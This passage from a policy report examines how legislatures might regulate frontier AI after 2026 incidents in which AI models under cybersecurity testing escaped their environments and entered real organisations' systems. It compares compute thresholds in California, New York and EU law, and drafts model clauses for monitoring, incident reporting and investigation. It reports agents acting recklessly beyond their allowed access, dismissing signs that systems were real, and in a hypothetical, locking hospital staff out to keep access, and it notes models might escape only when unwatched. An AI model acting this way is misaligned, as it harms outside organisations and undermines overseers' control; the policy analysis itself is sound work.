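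One such rule requires oil tankers to have double hulls. Congress passed it in the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, after the single-hulled Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in March 1989. The Act required new tankers in American waters to have a second hull inside the first, with a space between them, so that a collision or grounding that broke the outer hull might not release the oil. Owners had to retire or convert existing single-hull tankers in stages up to 2015. The International Maritime Organization, which sets rules for world shipping, adopted a similar requirement in 1992.

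The requirement remained in force, and there is good evidence that it helped. Using US Coast Guard records, Yip, Talley and Jin estimated in 2011 that double hulls reduced the average spill size by 62 percent in tanker accidents and by 20 percent in tank-barge accidents.

Like the container mandate, this rule is a design standard that Congress wrote into a statute after public alarm, and Congress acted much faster, within 17 months of the disaster. But shipbuilders already knew how to build double hulls, and owners had up to 25 years to replace ships that would eventually have worn out anyway. Inspectors could easily check whether a tanker complied. The United States could also turn away a single-hull tanker without stopping trade, because other ships could carry the oil.

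## AI incidents and AI rules at the end of 2026

Congress could require double hulls in 1990 because shipbuilders already knew how to make them. Legislators who want to regulate advanced AI have no remedy that well established. By early December 2026, no AI system had caused a disaster comparable to a reactor meltdown, and Congress had passed no law on the most powerful models. But in the second half of the year it emerged that models from four leading companies had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. California, New York and the European Union already had laws aimed at the most powerful models, but each law uses a numerical threshold that is becoming outdated.

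### What the companies disclosed

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Anthropic had asked the models to break into fictional companies and told them they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

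In the case Anthropic considered most damaging, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, 15 outside systems ran harmful software that a model had published. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by then had not noticed anything.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

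Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day its search began. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

### An explanation that lasted six weeks

In its first account, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as failures of the test set-up. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were part of the exercise.

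In September Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation after looking more closely at the models' written reasoning and rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence. It now thought the models had tended to dismiss signs that they were on the real internet, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. Anthropic added that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. In August it had also found a fourth incident, from January, in records its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

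Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned task. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models took that action only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result is weak evidence of how they would behave outside a test. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate all four incidents.

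If a legislature had acted on the July account, it might have required companies only to isolate their test environments. That would still have been useful, since Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but it would not have addressed models that explain away evidence of harm. Romano's warning about laws passed before anyone understands a crisis usually applies to events that take years to explain, but in this case the company with the best access to the evidence changed its mind in six weeks.

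### A serious incident or a warning of one?

Some people already think the hacks should lead to legislation. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote in a letter to congressional leaders that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar sees the OpenAI case as more about containment than about an attacker, and argues that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. On this view, the companies ran dangerous tests in environments they hadn't properly secured.

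Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event doesn't clearly include or exclude these incidents. It covers events that only reveal possible future harm, as these did. But it also requires the public and policymakers to learn of an event at virtually the same time, and they learned of these incidents from company announcements, in some cases months afterwards. The incidents also didn't harm one identifiable community.

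Of the earlier cases, the 2026 hacks are probably most like the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977, a minor event that preceded the accident at Three Mile Island. The hacks also caused little harm. They matter more as evidence, because they happened at several companies and Anthropic's pre-release safety tests had not predicted them.

### Three laws

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models". These are models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish its own plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, but the law specifies little about how to make a model safe. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Because the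 company chooses both the method and much of the goal, the law sets neither a design standard nor a performance standard.

New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold and, after amendments in 2026, a similar structure. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act is much broader and covers many uses of AI, but it has extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

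| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations |
| Other triggers | Full duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Same revenue test | The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
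| Who can change the threshold | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | The legislature | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or Council objects |

Illinois has also passed such a law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Why California's law missed the hacks

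SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", and the definition is narrow. There are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured
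- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The first three require serious harm to have happened already, while the fourth requires deception instead. State officials concluded that the Hugging Face hack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Anthropic's cases would probably have fallen outside the definition too, because nobody was hurt and the company found no concealment.

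The law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, blames Governor Gavin Newsom for this. In 2024 Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request. That wording would have been much more likely to cover a model that broke out of its test environment.

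The narrow definition makes SB 53 less effective at its main purpose, which is to produce evidence for later rules. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench bad policies and acting too late may leave people exposed. The evidence gathered under the law is supposed to ease that dilemma. Yet in the law's first year, the most important evidence reached the public because companies chose to release it. A company that kept quiet about a similar hack might not have violated SB 53.

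The European definition is broader in some ways, since it includes serious harm to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. All the incidents Anthropic described took place in tests, some on models it had not yet released, so it is unclear how far the reporting duty applies to them.

California may tighten its AI law, SB 53. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the state released next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

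### How a compute threshold gets out of date

President Joe Biden used the 10²⁶ figure in an executive order of October 2023 to decide which models companies had to report, when no released model was known to exceed it. California and New York adopted the same number. Like Japan's 40-year limit on reactors, it was a reasonable place to start looking more closely, but nobody derived it from a measurement of danger, and no calculation shows that models become dangerous at that point.

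The number of training operations depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. A common estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are pieces of words. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³), or 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above all three thresholds.

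Suppose that each year, better training methods let a developer get the same ability from a third of the operations needed the year before. This rate is only an illustration of how such improvements affect a fixed threshold.

| Year | Operations needed for the same ability | Over the California and New York threshold? | Over the EU threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
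| 2 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 3 | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

As methods improve, developers can train an equally capable and equally dangerous model with less compute, so a fixed compute threshold becomes looser. Cheaper chips also let more companies train models above the threshold, so it can become stricter too, as the stock exchange's 250-point trigger did. Both can happen at once, in which case the rule covers some large but unremarkable models and misses smaller, more capable ones.

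There is now good evidence of the first effect. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some at the frontier of what AI could do. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which California also counts. So 14 months after Newsom signed SB 53, some of the world's most capable models appear to fall outside its definition of a frontier model.

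The consequences are different under each law:

- In California, Anthropic probably remains a large frontier developer, because its revenue is far above $500 million and it needs only one model over the threshold. But the duties to publish a risk report before release and to report incidents apply to frontier models, not to everything the company makes.
- New York uses the same number, so its law will have the same gap on the day it takes effect.
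- In Europe, many of these models are probably still above 10²⁵, though some may have used much less than 10²⁶. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold after considering its abilities, its number of users and other factors.

The gap may matter for Claude Opus 4.7, the model that reached the real company's database. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same LessWrong discussion, guesses that Anthropic's largest models exceeded 10²⁶ operations but that several versions of Claude Opus, including 4.7, did not. If Nesov is right, SB 53 would not have required a report even if the hack had injured someone.

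### The case for keeping the number anyway

One advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can calculate the number of operations before training starts, so they know in advance which rules will apply, whereas nobody can be sure how a model will perform on a test of dangerous abilities until the model exists. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that a definition can burden fairly harmless models or miss risky ones, which is a reason to update the threshold regularly but not necessarily to abandon it.

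Outsiders cannot easily check how much compute a model used. Nesov estimated that the Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, then lowered the estimate after Kaplan's post. A regulator would need access to company records to estimate it more accurately.

AI companies have started to discuss an alternative. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A lower loss usually means a more capable model, however much computing was used to train it. Kaplan welcomes the idea but notes that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A limit on loss could therefore go out of date too, if more of companies' progress came from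 that later stage.

### Who can move the threshold

The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a California agency set the compute threshold from 2027. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The final law instead requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and send recommendations to the legislature, which must adopt any change itself, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

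The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, less than a month after Kaplan's post. The department must consider how simple a definition is, whether developers can tell in advance if it covers them, and whether outsiders can verify it. It must also consider federal and international thresholds.

This arrangement is better than the one Congress gave the container-scanning mandate, because someone has to review the number on a fixed schedule, which makes a bad number harder to overlook. But a review doesn't force anyone to replace a bad number, and the 250-point trigger went out of date even though regulators had expected regular reviews of it.

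The European Commission has a stronger power, because the AI Act requires it to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within a few months. This power is closer to that of the NRC, which could revise its own hydrogen rule. It also carries the same risk, since the Commission can use it to weaken the rule quickly under political pressure as well as to update it for new research.

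Neither SB 53 nor the EU Act has an expiry date. But SB 53 lets state officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports, so Congress could make part of it unnecessary without a repeal.

### The federal government's improvised system

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 calling for a voluntary framework in which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create any licensing requirement.

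On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. In October, an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result as a licensing system in practice.

This looks like what Thelen and colleagues call conversion, since officials put export controls to a new use. It let the government act within weeks, without waiting for Congress. But companies cannot look up a compute threshold or a standard of proof in a published law, and no legislature has agreed to the new use. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. A later president could also drop it without a vote.

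One of several bills before Congress, from Hawley and Blumenthal, would create a federal programme to assess and monitor advanced AI systems. As introduced in 2025, the bill has the same 10²⁶ threshold as California's law. A sunset clause would end the programme after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the bill requires a plan for permanent oversight within about a year. This is fairly close to what Romano recommends, except that the department running the programme would write the plan instead of independent experts.

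Solender lists two other bipartisan proposals. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, are promoting a broad bill called the Frontier Act. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want to require companies to build into their systems a "kill switch" that a person could activate. This is a design standard, and it may have the weakness of many such rules. The device is easy to describe to voters, but it helps only if someone notices a problem in time, and Anthropic took months to discover its incidents.

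Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The bill would let the government block a model only if it persuaded a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, but the company said it would rewrite this part because it was not precise enough. The bill's final form is therefore unsettled, including any provision for review or expiry.

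None of these proposals became law before the November elections. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Democrats won both chambers and take control in January 2027, which makes a law more likely. They would still need Trump's signature or large majorities in both chambers to override his veto.

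### A commission without a disaster

Zoë Baird, a former Commerce Department adviser, wants Congress to set up a bipartisan commission on AI and give it six months to produce a first report. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes that its members include leaders of congressional committees, former officials, independent experts and representatives of the public and of companies, including AI developers. It would answer four questions:

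1. What should the federal government do, and what abilities does it need to build?
2. What are the duties of companies that develop or use AI, and how should the government enforce them?
3. How should companies, agencies and allied countries share information about risks?
4. Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

These are mostly questions about how to organise a government. Unlike the Kemeny and Brady investigators, Baird's commission would not have to explain a particular event, so it could start at once. But it would have no accident to check its ideas against.

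Baird's first precedent is the commission that reviewed American intelligence agencies after the Cold War. Years before the attacks of 2001, it suggested that the agencies focus more on threats such as terrorism. Baird counts this as a success, but the attacks still happened, and the 9/11 Commission later found that the agencies had not adapted. The case is therefore weak evidence that advice will change much before something goes badly wrong.

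The second is a task force convened in April 2002 by the Markle Foundation, which Baird then led. Within six months it drew up a plan for agencies to share information more widely, and the 9/11 Commission later took up many of its ideas. This example is more encouraging because early work gave the official investigators something to build on, although it took a disaster to create the demand for it.

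Baird hoped that Congress would start quickly so that its new members would be ready to legislate by spring. If the new Congress created the commission in January 2027, the first report would arrive in July at the earliest. Baird would require government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside AI companies right away, without waiting for the report. Instead of a commission, Lieu has privately suggested a bipartisan House select committee to Democratic leaders. Its members, unlike outside commissioners, could vote on their own recommendations.

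### Act now or wait?

Baird argues that industries rarely ask for regulation or warn that their own products could be catastrophic, so when they do, the debate about whether to act should be over. In a September post, Trump instead took the industry's warnings as a reason for suspicion, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them.

Companies sometimes support a rule because they already follow it and their competitors do not. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so a law requiring frameworks would cost them fairly little. A company's warning is more convincing when the company also presents evidence against its own interests, such as Anthropic's finding that its first explanation was wrong.

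The history of earlier disasters provides a better argument for acting early. Legislators in a hurry tend to adopt proposals that already exist. In calmer times they can hold hearings and run trials first. Congress passed the REAL ID Act without hearings, and it required container scanning before trials had finished. The Acid Rain Program of 1990 shows that Congress can pass a major reform without waiting for a catastrophe. An AI disaster might also do so much harm that waiting to learn from it would be unacceptable.

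The case for waiting to legislate depends on how quickly the technology changes. California's threshold stopped covering some leading models within about 14 months, and a federal statute with the same threshold could be harder to correct. A premature law might also commit a new agency to the wrong problem. The incidents of 2026 involved models being tested, and a rule focused on testing would do little about a model that caused harm after release.

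This is a strong argument against putting a particular number or device in a statute, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to report what goes wrong, because waiting for more evidence makes sense only if someone is collecting it. A reporting rule that is too broad mainly creates paperwork and some risk to confidential information. If the rule is too narrow, as California's seems to be, officials may lose the chance to learn from small failures before a large one.

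## Drafting a rule after a serious AI incident

The hacks of 2026 did little harm, so legislators could still take their time. They would have less time after an incident like the following hypothetical one.

A company called Northgate tests whether its AI agent can break into a simulated hospital. A mistake in the set-up leaves the test connected to the internet, and the agent gets into the real network of a group of four hospitals. It changes hundreds of staff passwords to protect its access, and for 19 hours doctors cannot open patients' records. The hospitals postpone 340 operations and divert ambulances. One patient dies after a longer ambulance journey, and doctors disagree about whether the delay contributed to the death.

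The explanations also conflict. Northgate blames the contractor that set up the test, and the contractor blames the hospitals' outdated software. Outside researchers suspect the agent saw signs that the network was real and ignored them. The model behind the agent took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

### The hasty clause

Bills can follow an event very quickly. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported on one just two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' breakout. After the hospital incident, a legislature might pass something like this:

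> (a) No company may run an AI agent unless the monitoring program Halyard 3 watches it at all times.
>
> (b) This section covers agents that use a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.
>
> (c) Every company shall comply within 180 days.
>
> (d) The Secretary may extend the deadline for any company by a year, and may renew the extension, if compliance is impracticable.

Halyard 3 is also invented. The clause is short, and an inspector could easily check whether the program was running. But it would not have covered Northgate's agent, whose model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and it would cover an agent that books restaurant tables if its model were large enough. The clause would guarantee customers for Halyard's maker, which would then have little reason to improve the program. If the program worked badly, the Secretary could keep extending the deadline, as with container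 scanning, and nobody would have to admit that the clause had failed.

### A purpose, and a way to measure success

> The purpose of this Act is to keep AI agents under test out of computer systems whose owners have not agreed to the test. Each year the agency shall stage escapes without warning and publish the share that companies detect.

In a staged escape, government staff imitate an AI agent leaving the test network and see whether the company notices. These tests measure success even in a year without a disaster. Suppose they stage 40 escapes and companies detect 30, or 75 percent. If companies also report 12 real escapes, the true number is probably nearer 16 (12 ÷ 0.75).

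The share-trade database had no such measure, and almost 14 years after requiring the database, the SEC was still asking the public how effective it was.

The estimate of 16 assumes that real escapes are as easy to notice as staged ones, which may be wrong. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a company's reported escapes can fall either because its models do not try to escape or because they try only when nobody is watching. The agency would have to keep making its staged escapes harder to spot, and Congress should not treat a good detection rate as proof of safety.

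### A duty framed by its result

> A company that tests an agent must prevent it from reaching outside systems without their owners' consent, and must be able to stop it within ten minutes of an alarm. A company that tests on equipment not connected to any outside network meets the duty to prevent access.

Under this version, Northgate could use Halyard 3, switch to a better program, or use a method nobody has thought of yet. Reactor owners gained similar freedom over hydrogen monitors in 2003. The final sentence of the clause is a design standard, which helps small companies that cannot afford to prove their own method works.

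A performance standard can easily become too vague to enforce. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a broad U.S. House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have outside organisations judge whether a developer has reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no common unit for comparing the two. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar problem in the EU AI Act, which counts some breaches of fundamental rights law as serious incidents. Before a company could apply that test, someone would have to list the relevant obligations and work out how a breach of each would appear in the company's data.

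The hospital duty is narrower, because investigators can usually tell whether an agent reached an outside system. But if one device clearly worked best, as double hulls did for tankers, Congress would do better to require it.

### Numbers that can move both ways

> This Act covers agents that reach the score the agency sets on a test of hacking ability. Until the agency sets a score, the Act covers agents that use a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The agency shall review these numbers every year and may raise or lower them after publishing its evidence. It may not move the number of operations above 10²⁶ or below 10²⁴.

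The stock exchanges' 250-point trigger shows why the numbers in a rule need regular review. An agency also needs the power to change all of them, which California's vetoed SB 1047 would not have provided. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review note, explains that the bill would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold but not the cost threshold.

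The note cites a projection that the cost of 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. At a steady rate, the cost would fall about 28 percent a year and drop below $100 million in about a year and a half. After that, a model could exceed the limit on operations and still fall outside the law because it cost too little.

The FRONTIER Act would require a review of its threshold of 10²⁶ operations at least every two years, but the official in charge could only raise it. Raising the threshold would help if cheaper chips led the law to cover too many harmless models, but it would not address the problem that appeared in 2026, when capable models needed fewer operations.

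An agency may also fail to use its power because formal rulemaking is slow. Dickinson notes that agencies often turn instead to guidance and informal enforcement, which are harder for the public to scrutinise. A president may also press the agency to raise the threshold until the law covers almost nobody. The upper limit of 10²⁶ prevents the most extreme increases, though Congress would have to change that limit if it became outdated.

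### A pilot before the full duty

> Within three months the agency shall begin a six-month trial with at least six companies, including the two largest developers and two small ones. An independent evaluator shall publish the results. The full duty begins six months later for large companies and eighteen months later for small ones, unless the evaluator finds that no tested method works. In that case the agency shall propose another method within six months. Until the full duty begins, companies shall disconnect all hacking tests from outside networks.

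The container-scanning trial came too late to inform the law and had little access to the busiest ports, so the draft rule requires the two largest developers to take part in its trial. Small companies get more time to comply, as tanker owners did when double hulls became mandatory. The FRONTIER Act also varies its duties by company size to avoid "one-size-fits-all mandates", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*.

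The temporary ban on connected tests deals with most of the risk to hospitals during the trial, although it is blunt and would stop some useful research. Companies might make the trial fail to delay the duty, but that would also prolong the ban.

### Someone in charge, and money to pay for it

> The agency's director is responsible for carrying out this Act. An independent board shall investigate serious incidents but may not write rules. Companies that test covered agents shall pay fees to cover the agency's costs. Congress shall fund the board.

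The container law did not settle who would run or pay for the scans. Dickinson and Frazier argue that requiring audits or technical reports without paying for experts to assess them creates only the appearance of oversight. The FRONTIER Act is open to this criticism. It would create an under secretary in the Commerce Department to run the new system, but *Congress moves at tech pace* says that the act provides no money, and that the official would have no fixed term and would not need Senate approval.

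An agency funded by companies' fees may become reluctant to shut down their projects, and legislators can quietly weaken a publicly funded one by cutting its budget. The redraft funds the regulator through fees, because its workload grows with the industry, and the investigators with public money, because their findings may embarrass the companies. If Congress stopped funding the investigative board, the companies would still have to report incidents and keep their records.

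### Waivers that get harder to renew

> The agency may give a company a six-month waiver if the company shows what it cannot yet do and how it will protect outside systems in the meantime. The agency may renew the waiver once, for three months, after an independent tester confirms that the company has made progress. The agency shall publish its reasons each time.

The Department of Homeland Security could renew the container waiver every two years by showing the same difficulties again. Under the redraft, a company would need new evidence to get a shorter extension, after which the waiver would end. The FRONTIER Act similarly limits the government's own powers. An emergency order to suspend a model would last 45 days at first and 90 days once final, and the government could renew it only after a new finding of danger.

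A firm end to waivers can do great harm if an essential service depends on them, as seaborne imports depended on the container waiver. It would be a mistake in a rule on agents that hospitals use to treat patients, because ending the waiver could disrupt care. The risk is lower in a rule on testing agents, because a company that cannot test its agent safely can stop the test, and few people outside the company will suffer.

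### Limits on what officials may do with the records

> Officials may use the records that companies provide under this Act only to investigate incidents, enforce the Act and write safety rules. Any other use requires a new law. A company's report to the agency is not evidence against the company in a lawsuit, but its original records may be.

Border officials found new uses for travellers' photographs without needing new legislation. Records of a hospital incident could include medical information, staff messages and details of security weaknesses, so a limit on reusing them is worth having, even if it sometimes stops officials from using a record for a good purpose, such as investigating an unrelated crime.

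Protecting incident reports from being used against the companies that file them encourages those companies to be frank. Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would keep reports out of civil, criminal and administrative cases against the developer. It would also bar federal, state and local governments from using the information to regulate or penalise the developer, except to deal with a risk to the public or enforce the reporting duty.

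That protection is probably too broad, because a regulator should be able to change a company's obligations after learning what went wrong. The dead patient's family also has a claim to the facts. Under the redraft, they could not use Northgate's explanation to the agency, but they could ask a court for the agent's original records.

### Review, and what happens if nobody acts

> Independent reviewers shall report on the technical duties four years after the full duty begins for large companies. Those duties end a year after the report unless the agency renews them. If the report is late, the technical duties continue until a year after it appears, but for no more than three extra years. The duties to report incidents, keep records and cooperate with investigators have no end date.

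A rule can have an expiry date, a compulsory review or neither. The choice matters most when officials are too busy or divided to decide.

| | If nobody acts | Most dangerous when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The rule ends | The rule protects people without their noticing, or a lapse is hard to reverse | Security rules for chemical plants, which lapsed in 2023 |
| Compulsory review | The rule stays | Nobody has to respond to the findings | The 250-point trigger, which outlasted plans for quarterly reviews |
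| No end date | The rule stays and may get no attention | The rule contains a number or device that ages, or gives officials growing access to private data | Container scanning |

Letting a rule expire is especially risky when it guards against rare disasters, because a quiet period is weak evidence of whether the rule works. Suppose serious incidents happen at random, on average once every ten years. The chance of none in *t* years at a yearly rate *r* is e^(−rt), so the chance of five quiet years is e^(−0.5), or 61 percent. If the rule cuts the rate in half, the chance rises only to 78 percent. Legislators would probably see five quiet years whether or not the rule worked, and some would conclude they no longer needed it.

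Near misses and staged escapes are much more common than disasters, so the reviewers would have more cases to study. Dickinson and Frazier add that a statute should specify in advance who will conduct the review, what they will measure and which findings will lead to a change. Otherwise the review can become a formality.

The redraft treats a late report differently from a completed one so that a rule does not end just because an agency missed a deadline, as could happen to the NRC's aircraft rule. An agency that liked the rule could gain time by obstructing the reviewers, but the three-year limit keeps it from doing so indefinitely.

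Duties to report and investigate should last because they remain useful even when the technology changes. The agency would still have to update the definition of an incident and drop questions that produced only paperwork. Required isolation methods, test scores and stopping times are more likely to go out of date, so anyone who wants to keep them should have to show that they still work.

### Who investigates

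In American aviation, airlines fly the planes, the Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. The NTSB must investigate every civil aviation accident in the country and determine its probable cause (NTSB, *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, 2025). *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues that without this separation of roles, companies tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. It also supports a proposal to separate reporting from legal liability under the EU AI Act.

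In the nuclear industry, one agency both examines incidents and orders changes. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, combines features of the nuclear and aviation systems with American rules on dangerous biological research. The proposal has three phases:

1. Before releasing a powerful system, a company writes a detailed argument that it does not threaten national security. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument counts as an incident.
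2. The company reports an incident within 24 hours, and a government agency coordinates an emergency response if necessary.
3. The agency investigates with access to the system and its documents. It can then require all relevant companies to improve their safeguards, not just the one that had the incident.

If Northgate had claimed that its agent could not leave a test network, the escape would have counted as an incident even if nobody had been hurt. But Ortega's proposal covers only systems that the public can already use, so it would have to be extended to cover tests. The agency would also have more power than the NTSB. This would let it act faster, but it might have to investigate the failure of its own rules.

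Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding which incidents need international attention. Under one, any loss of control, theft of a model's weights or help with weapons of mass destruction qualifies immediately, even before the harm is known. This follows World Health Organization rules that require countries to report any case of smallpox. Another criterion groups small incidents with the same cause, as EU rules on financial firms do. If faulty test software let ten agents escape briefly, the escapes would be assessed together, even though each might look trivial alone.

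The researchers applied their criteria to ten incidents, some of them partly invented. Under the criteria, five would be escalated, two would prompt a lower-level alert, and three, including an alleged plot to make the poison ricin, would lead to no action. Because the group designed both the criteria and the trial, the trial is a useful check on the wording but not independent evidence that the system would work.

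| Proposal | Relevant trigger | Deadline | Power to investigate | Would it cover the hospital incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Attempts to gain unauthorised access; near misses | 7 days | Subpoenas and investigations to enforce the Act | Probably, if the agency's thresholds covered the model |
| FRONTIER Act | Loss of control, with no need for harm | 72 hours | None, according to *Congress moves at tech pace* | No, because the model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations |
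| Ortega | An event that weakens a safety claim | 24 hours | Access to systems and documents | Only if extended to tests |
| Gomez and colleagues | Loss of the developer's control | None specified | None; the criteria only sort incidents | Yes |

The AI Incident Reporting Act also exempts behaviour that appears solely because an evaluation was designed to produce it, if the model is not in use and would not behave similarly in use. Northgate might argue that this exemption applies because it had asked its agent to hack. To prevent that argument, a reporting rule should cover any effect on an outside system, whatever the purpose of the test.

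An investigating body needs its own statute. In 2022 the US government used an executive order to set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, partly modelled on the NTSB. *Congress moves at tech pace* credits the board with a good investigation of an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems, although it had no subpoena power. In January 2025 the government dissolved it during another investigation. A bipartisan bill would now create a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026). Utah officials and the Aspen Institute have proposed that states conduct similar investigations, but one person involved told StateScoop that these were "a ways off".

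Investigators also need access to the relevant evidence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) examines one incident from the perspectives of the model's developer, the company using it and an outside regulator, who reach different conclusions because they have different access. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends keeping activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used. In the hospital case, the board would need Northgate's records of the agent's reasoning and the hospitals' records of what changed on their network. If the hospitals' computers routinely overwrote their network records, the board would have to secure those first.

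Publishing the findings matters too. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that EU law makes providers investigate serious incidents but doesn't specifically require providers of AI systems to report what they find. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that collecting reports doesn't reduce risk unless someone analyses them and changes something.

Even a respected investigator may struggle to get that change. After a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, the NTSB (2026) made 74 findings and 50 recommendations. In February 2026 it told Congress that a proposed law would leave out many of those recommendations, including a requirement for a collision-warning technology called ADS-B In. Legislators revised the bill with the board's help, but in July the board's chair was still urging them to end their standoff (Shepardson, 2026). A law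 on AI incidents should at least make the regulator answer each recommendation publicly by a fixed date.

### What to ask a commission, and what to enact first

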